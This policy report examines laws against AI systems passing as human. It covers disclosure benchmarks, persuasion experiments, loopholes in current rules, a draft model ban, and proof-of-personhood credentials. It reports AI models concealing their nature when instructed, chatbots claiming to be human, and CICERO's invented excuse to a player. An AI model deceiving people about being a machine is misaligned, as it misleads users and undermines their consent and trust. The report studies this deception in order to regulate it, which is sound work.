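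In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute asked six text models and two speech models whether they were AI. As plain assistants, most of the text models admitted it almost every time. When given a simple human character to play, most did so less than half the time. When the instructions told them to conceal it, every text model's rate fell below 1.5%. Adding a contrary instruction to always disclose it raised the rate, but it stayed under 25%.

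The institute's later benchmark, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions that people had written or spoken themselves. The researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries a scene, such as a chat with customer service, and asked what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with a machine. Only 31% asked outright. Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), proposed a video call, or did not ask at all. People asked outright least often in the scenarios that involved deception. On dating sites, they probably held back because the question would offend a real match.

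The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role with no instructions about disclosure. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model, and models disclosed less in scenes involving scams and dating than in customer service. Among the best performers, a single instruction to conceal that they were AI cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. The benchmark dates from spring 2026, so newer models may behave better.

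Utah's general rule, which applies only when a person asks a clear question, would help fewer than a third of the people in this experiment, and fewer still in the situations where they most need it. The European Commission's guidelines would also help people who asked "Are you married?" Because the rates varied, a shop owner who gives a chatbot a name and a personality cannot assume that it will tell the truth when asked. The owner has to test it in that role, since a good result from the plain assistant is almost no evidence of how the chatbot will answer in character.

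These audits also partly support the EU's decision to bind the builder. GPT-5.1 shows that a builder can train a model to disclose that it is an AI when it plays an ordinary role. But no model in the audits reliably resisted an operator who wanted it to lie, so the operator needs a duty as well.

### What a notice costs, and whom it helps

Companies have had a commercial reason not to disclose that their bots are bots. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues ran a field experiment in which chatbots or human workers made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers cut the conversation short because they thought the bot knew less and cared less, though it otherwise said the same things.

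This is also the best evidence that who is calling is material to customers. A company that fears losing four-fifths of its sales cannot easily argue that its customers didn't care. But the evidence comes from one experiment on one kind of sales call, done before most people had used a capable chatbot, and customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly.

More recent work suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI may not weaken persuasion at all. Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes studies in which participants debated everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was human, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's first opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They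 saw little point in arguing with something whose position they believed to be fixed.

The two findings are compatible because a customer who hears that the caller is a machine may hang up, while one who stays in the conversation may lower their guard. People also give up less by changing an opinion about exercise than by buying something. Even so, legislators should not promise that labels will protect people from manipulation.

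AI also does not need to seem human to persuade. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters across 18,978 conversations, and raised nearly three times as much for a charity as canvassers did. Its advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match it. A bot posing as a person in a live chat has to keep roughly to those limits, so the pretence may make it less persuasive.

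Dennett feared that the owners of these systems would talk the public into bad policies. A field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, weakens one version of that fear. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that for eight weeks quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point, compared with 0.36, or about 21 points, after one openly persuasive conversation. The participants in the eight-week test knew they were using a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about accounts that pass as fellow citizens. Only the chatbot's purpose was hidden, and a label identifying it as a chatbot would not have revealed that.

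There is less evidence on whether reminders during a conversation help. *Disclosure By Design* points out that people stop noticing repeated warnings, and that interruptions spoil role-play users have chosen. Gausen and her colleagues therefore prefer that a bot disclose that it is a bot whenever someone asks, though they concede that this does nothing for people who never think to ask. Companion users start out knowing they are talking to software, but *RealityTest* includes a few reports from people who became less sure over time. Reminders could help them, and might have helped Wongbandue. If Tomaino is right, though, reminders could also make users less inclined to argue with the bot. None of these experiments tested reminders over weeks with lonely or confused people, the people legislators had in mind.

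### Five ways around the rules

The cases so far show five gaps through which a bot can pass as human without its operator clearly breaking the law.

| Gap | Example | A rule that leaves it open | A rule that narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot contradicts its notice | Max | Maine, probably | Washington, from 2027 |
| Few people notice the notice | JDI Dating's icon | South Korea, which accepts a line in the terms of service | The EU guidelines |
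| A human is nominally in charge | A clerk who approves replies unread | California's 2018 law | The EU guidelines, which require proper review |
| The purpose is not on the law's list | The Zurich accounts, Billie | California's 2018 law | Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which lists no purposes |
| Nobody can reach the operator | Dating scams run from abroad | All of them | Rules for phone companies and platforms |

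A company can deliberately make a notice inconspicuous without being dishonest. Gausen and colleagues found small disclaimers on Character.AI and on Anthropic's Claude in January 2026, and suggested that the design may preserve immersion for users who want it while technically satisfying the rules. The small type hardly matters for Claude, since people open it knowing it is an AI. A disclaimer of the same size does much less to inform people when it appears under a flirtatious persona in Messenger, among messages from friends. Rules on how prominent a disclaimer must be should therefore depend on where people encounter the bot.

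Accounts with only nominal human involvement are harder to deal with, because some of that involvement is real. The Zurich researchers read every comment and called their accounts "semi-automated", so they could argue that the accounts were not bots under California's definition. But they read the comments to check for harm and let the false life stories through, so their review did not protect users from the deception. The test should be whether a person stands behind the claim to be human. An employee who approves the sentence "I was 15" about an invented childhood makes the deception worse.

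Laws that ban bot deception only for listed purposes miss harms that legislators did not foresee. California's legislators were not thinking of academics who run bots, or of a bot that invites a sick man to its supposed apartment. A general ban on bots posing as humans would have covered both, though in the United States it would have to survive the free-speech objections that Lamo and Calo raised.

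The largest gap is operators who cannot be found. A criminal abroad can download an open model, remove any label and ignore every statute described so far. Gausen and colleagues argue for building disclosure into the model because deployers can remove disclosure added any other way, but their tests show how easily an operator can switch it off. A ban on AI impersonation adds little to fraud law against such people, and enforcement has to go through whoever carries the messages. Reddit could remove accounts without knowing who owned them, and the Federal Communications Commission could reach the company that carried the fake Biden calls, but both acted after the deception had taken place.

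## A draft ban built from the borrowed parts and tested on five cases

None of the older laws or newer bot rules closes all five gaps, but each contains parts that a new ban could use.

| Regime | Resemblance | Mental element | Whose belief counts | Effect of a notice | Who enforces | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit money | Close enough to a real note to pass | Intent to defraud (US); intent that someone accept it as genuine, with lesser offences below that (UK) | An honest, sensible, unsuspecting person | "Prop" is no defence | Police and prosecutors | 23 US convictions for passing or possessing fakes, fiscal 2026 to May |
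| Passing off | Name, shape or packaging like a rival's | None | A substantial number of real customers | Works only if it stops them being misled | Rival traders | Many judgments, none found on machines passing as people |
| US trade mark counterfeiting | Mark almost identical to a registered one | Knowledge that the mark is fake | Buyers and people who see the goods later | Telling the buyer is no defence | Prosecutors, and mark owners in civil courts | 18 convictions, fiscal 2026 to March |
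| California, 2018 | None; the account must be almost wholly automated | Intent to mislead about identity and deceive about content | Nobody's | Complete defence if clear | State and local prosecutors | None found |
| Maine | May seem human | None | A reasonable consumer | Apparently a complete defence | The state, under its unfair trade practices law | None known |
| Utah | None | None | A customer who clearly asks | Safe harbour if it lasts throughout | Consumer protection division | None known |
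| Washington, from 2027 | Human-like companion | Carelessness about false claims | Nobody's | Required, and the bot must not contradict it | Attorney general and consumers | Not yet in force |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Any system that converses with people, unless plainly AI | None, though it affects the fine | A well-informed, observant person | Satisfies the duty if clear and prompt | National authorities and the AI Office | None reported by September 2026 |
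| China, companion rules | Imitates a person's character | None | Nobody's | Required even if the AI is obvious | Government agencies | None known |
| South Korea | None; any generative AI service, unless plainly AI | None | Users | Satisfies the duty, even in the terms of service | Ministry | Fines on hold for at least a year |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anything likely to mislead | None | A reasonable consumer, on a point that affects their decision | Cures the deception if clear | FTC | At least four settlements over invented people since 2014 |

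The regimes that send people to prison all require intent or knowledge, and those that require neither impose civil penalties. This suggests a ban with two levels.

### A model rule

The following text is an illustration. No legislature has considered it.

1. An AI system passes as human when an ordinary, sensible person in the position of someone it communicates with, who has no reason to suspect a machine, could believe that a human being is speaking. If the operator aims the system at a particular group, the test is an ordinary member of that group.
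2. Anyone who uses an AI system to communicate with other people must not let it pass as human, and anyone who builds a system for that purpose must design it to disclose that it is AI. Neither duty depends on intent. A person who took reasonable measures, including testing, is not liable for an isolated lapse.
3. A notice satisfies these duties if it comes at the start and is as bold and precise as the impression it corrects. It fails if the system then claims to be human, or claims a body, a family or a past that only a human being could have.
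4. It is a crime to use an AI system intending that someone take it for a human being, and intending to obtain money, property or services through that belief.
5. Anyone who supplies a model, an account or a connection must stop supplying a customer whom they know to be breaking this rule. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge counts as having it. Nobody may supply a persona designed to pass as human without disclosure.
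6. The rule does not apply to fiction that the person asked for, to people who agreed beforehand that they might be dealing with a machine, or to research that a public authority has approved and whose participants learn the truth afterwards.
7. A person who reads a message before sending it under their own name is the speaker, whatever software wrote it.

The resemblance test is the *Weber* test for forged banknotes, applied from the position of whoever encounters the fake, as in *Iconix*. The word "could" comes from California's failed AB 410, and the sentence about particular groups follows the FTC's practice.

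The civil duty applies regardless of intent, as Maine's law does, and binds the builder as well as the user, as the EU's does. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason for leaving intent out. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, but the people who deploy an AI system did not choose its words. For example, Meta tried to train CICERO, a system built to play the board game Diplomacy with people, to be honest. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023, *AI Deception*). A prosecutor could hardly have shown that anyone at Meta intended that lie. The model rule would not require such proof, though Meta could plead its efforts to make CICERO honest as a defence.

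That defence comes from Washington's law. Reason Foundation, a think tank, asked legislators for a similar one in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026). It would protect operators who disclose that the service is AI and adopt two protocols, one to stop it from claiming to be human and one for users at risk of suicide. The think tank objected that terms such as "excessive praise" were too vague to obey, but considered the disclosure duty concrete. The model rule also requires testing, because an operator can adopt a protocol without following it and Diep's audit found that instructions alone are not enough.

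The notice clause combines *Norman v Bennett* with Washington's rule against contradicting the notice. The crime borrows its intention requirement from the British currency offences and adds a requirement that the person act for the purpose of gain. Without the second requirement, a bank manager who chose a warm voice for Claire could go to prison over a truthful call about a stolen card. The company that sold Anna's counselling would be guilty, because it obtained its clients' money by making them think they were paying for a human counsellor.

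The suppliers' duty is the American trade mark test for marketplaces, and because of *Cox* a statute should now spell that test out. The ban on ready-made personas comes from the English cases on instruments of fraud. The research exception resembles the EU's but requires a public authority's approval, since a university commission had approved the original design of the Zurich experiment. The last clause protects people who use a synthetic voice because they have lost the ability to speak, as the Federal Communications Commission proposed.

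### The rule applied to five cases

The bank changes Claire's script so that every call begins "I'm an AI agent calling for your bank." The model rule clearly allows this, though a judge might still have to decide whether one sentence is as bold as the human-sounding voice that follows it. It probably is for a two-minute call about a suspicious payment. That is less clear for an hour-long conversation about a mortgage, or for a call in which the customer hands the phone to her husband, who did not hear the notice. A careful bank would have Claire repeat the notice when a new person comes on the line.

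A companion app carries a clear label, but when a subscriber asks the bot whether it is a real person, it says yes. The label no longer protects the company, which has to show that it tested the bot and that the answer was an isolated lapse. Meta would have had to show the same for Max and Billie. The case is less clear if the subscriber had asked the bot to play a soldier writing home from a war and asked the question mid-story, because the question could be part of the game or a real doubt. A legislature could resolve this by requiring the bot to step out of character briefly whenever the question might be sincere, though this would spoil some games.

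*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) takes a stricter view of consent. It suggests that a system might be justified in claiming selfhood after an extensive discussion of the risks with the user, for example to save a life. That standard is too demanding for a story about a soldier, but it points to a weakness in the model rule, which does not say how long consent lasts. A user who knew in March that the soldier was software may have become less sure by June. It is also unclear whether the company commits the crime, even if it told the bot to lie. Subscribers who knew they were buying software did not pay because they believed it was human, but some may have renewed because they had come to believe it.

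A gang abroad runs hundreds of AI personas on dating sites and asks its victims for money. The ban clearly covers the gang, but that is not very useful because nobody can easily reach it. The suppliers' duty is more useful. A company that runs the model on its own servers must close the gang's account once it learns what the account is for, and the dating site must remove the profiles. If the gang downloaded a model, the duty covers only the site and the firms that carry the gang's messages. One complaint may not be enough for a site to know that a profile is fake, and a gang that loses an account can open another the same day.

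Researchers post AI-written arguments in a debate forum from accounts that claim to belong to a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, as the Zurich team did. This breaks the civil duty, which is not limited to trade, because the readers had not agreed to take part and the researcher who checked each comment did not post it under their own name. It is not a crime, because the researchers were not seeking money, property or services. For the same reason, a campaign that ran ten thousand such accounts to win an election would face only civil penalties. A legislature could add votes to the list of gains, but in the United States it would then have to defend a criminal law about political speech, and even the civil duty would face a challenge there.

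The rule also gives little guidance on accounts that post almost nothing of their own. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes large numbers of fake accounts that only repost what real people have written. The accounts contain no AI-generated content, but they mislead readers about how many people agree. A judge would have to decide whether a name and a profile picture are enough to make someone believe a human being is "speaking".

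In the last case, a woman has a chatbot write a letter of condolence to her aunt, reads it and sends it under her own name. This doesn't break the rule. The aunt may think her niece found the words herself, but she is right that the letter comes from her niece. If the niece instead lets an AI agent answer her aunt's messages for a week without reading them, the aunt is talking to a machine, which the rule forbids. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that ChatGPT can control Apple's iMessage, so handing over the conversation takes little effort.

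The rule becomes arbitrary for cases that fall between these two. Someone who approves forty replies at a glance has technically read them, but has contributed less to them than someone who dictates detailed instructions and never sees the final wording. Fining relatives over condolence letters would also be absurd. A legislature could exempt private individuals from the user's duty and keep the builder's, as the EU does, so that the agent itself tells the aunt it is an AI.

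### Making the genuine article checkable

States protect money by punishing forgers, but central banks also build features such as watermarks into genuine notes, so a shopkeeper can refuse a fake without knowing who made it. The equivalent for people would be a credential that proves its holder is human. This could help with the foreign gang and the silent accounts, which the model rule handles badly.

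Adler and colleagues, with lead authors from OpenAI and Microsoft among them, describe a credential that would not reveal its holder's identity. Suppose a tax office issues it. Rosa shows that she has a tax number, the office checks that it has not given her a credential before, and her phone stores the new one. When she joins a dating site, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else about her. It also sends a pseudonym that works only on that site. If Rosa tries to open a second account, her phone sends the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse. Another site would receive a different pseudonym, so the two sites could not discover that they share a customer, even if they and the tax office pooled their records.

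Adler and colleagues assume that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. They want several issuers, each of which gives a person only one credential. A single issuer would have too much power over everybody's access to the internet, and unlimited credentials would let one person pose as a crowd.

Credentials would limit how many people one person can pretend to be. A scammer with thousands of AI personas would need hundreds or thousands of real people's credentials. But a credential does not show that a human is speaking. Adler and colleagues concede that a holder could hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent, and they expect businesses to emerge that do this for bots if sites do not limit how often each credential can be used. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) cites the precedent of Idena, a network that verified humans by having them take tests at the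 same time and found its members renting out their accounts. A credential would not help with the niece's automatic replies, because a program that uses her credential with her permission looks the same as she does.

Credentials could, however, protect the anonymous critic whom a politician reports as a bot. The critic could use one to show that a person runs the account without giving a name. This evidence would not be conclusive, but it would give the platform a good reason to leave the account up until somebody produced evidence of automation.

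The loss of privacy depends on who issues the credential. Porcelli's design uses the digital identity wallet that EU countries must offer their residents. An intermediary would check the wallet and give the person's browser a batch of anonymous tokens, and the browser would use one at each site it visited. The intermediary signs the tokens without seeing them, so it cannot recognise one later. A government that ran the intermediary, or obtained its records, would still know who had asked for tokens and how often, though not which sites they visited. It could also cancel a person's identity data, shutting that person out once the remaining tokens expired. The one-person limit does not work yet, because current wallets let a user create several pseudonyms with the same intermediary.

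Private issuers have had different problems. World, formerly Worldcoin, says it has verified about 18 million people by scanning their irises. According to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, World encrypts the scans so that it cannot read them and keeps no central database. Even so, Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found the collection of images excessive and ordered the scanning to stop in 2024. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there because it had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order for a similar reason. Torpey also notes that Sam Altman profits from both sides, since OpenAI makes fake video easier to produce while World sells proof that someone is real.

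Credentials could also exclude people without smartphones or identity documents, who would look like bots on any site that demanded a credential. A law that encourages credentials should therefore forbid platforms from treating the lack of one as evidence that an account is automated.

No system in 2026 offers everything Adler and colleagues describe. World's most visible product is a badge for video calls, which Zoom made available to its business customers on 18 October. The software compares the image from the iris scan, a live selfie and the video feed, and marks the participant as human if all three match. A check lasts 24 hours by default. Employers can extend it to 30 days, which makes the badge weaker evidence about any particular call. The investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are among the first users, but World named no bank as a customer.

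EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to launch their digital identity wallets, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the wallet will be optional. Digital rights groups warned in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

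Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are meanwhile developing something less ambitious, a protocol called PACT for recognising legitimate visitors without tracking them (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). Porcelli explains that it verifies something scarce, such as a subscription or a phone number, instead of a person. A fraudster can buy those for the same price as anyone else.

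### Bot-or-not laws and certification

AI researchers Park and colleagues recommend "bot-or-not" laws to help people tell machines from humans. Companies would have to say when a customer is dealing with a chatbot, the chatbot would have to introduce itself as an AI, and AI-generated images and videos would carry a sign such as a thick red border. They wanted to prevent cases like one in which a mental health provider used GPT-3 to offer counselling without clearly telling its users.

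They admit that dishonest users could remove the signs, and suggest further defences. A watermark would put a statistical pattern in the AI's output, and a company could keep a database of everything its system produced, so that anyone could check a suspicious text. They expect attackers to try to get around both. The database would also create a privacy problem, since the company would have to store what its system told each user in private conversations. They also propose digital signatures to prove that a text or video came from a particular person or organisation. Signatures mark the genuine article, as security features on banknotes do, but unlike Adler's credential they identify the author.

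Evans and colleagues address AI lies in general, not only lies about being human, and describe two ways to police them. Certifiers would examine a system before its release, and adjudicators would judge particular statements afterwards. Certifiers might block new designs that they did not know how to assess. Adjudicators would have to decide what is true, so a government that captured them could use them for censorship.

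The second danger is much smaller for a ban on AI impersonation. Adjudicators may disagree about a vaccine or a war, but whether the speaker is a machine is a narrow factual matter, and the operator usually knows. Certification is less promising here than it looks, because it works only if the system in use is the one the certifier examined, and a shop can turn a certified model into Anna with a paragraph of instructions. Evans and colleagues also suggest organisations that would try to get systems already in use to lie and would publish the results. This suits a ban on impersonation better, because an inspector can talk to Anna as a customer would.

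They raised one objection that applies to every rule of this type, including the model rule. If AI systems have to meet a higher standard of honesty than people, a dishonest operator gains even more by having its system pose as a person, and they did not know how a government would enforce a ban on doing so. As a fallback, they thought in 2021 that people could prove they were human in important situations by appearing on video of a quality too difficult to fake in real time. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, a case World now uses to advertise its Zoom badge.

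Their other suggestion has held up better. They expected enforcement to be fairly easy while a few companies controlled all the capable systems, and much harder once many people had them, as they now do. Rules could then still be enforced where there is a gatekeeper, such as an app store that admits only systems that meet its standard. A dating site could do the same, and it has a commercial reason to, because its customers pay to meet people.
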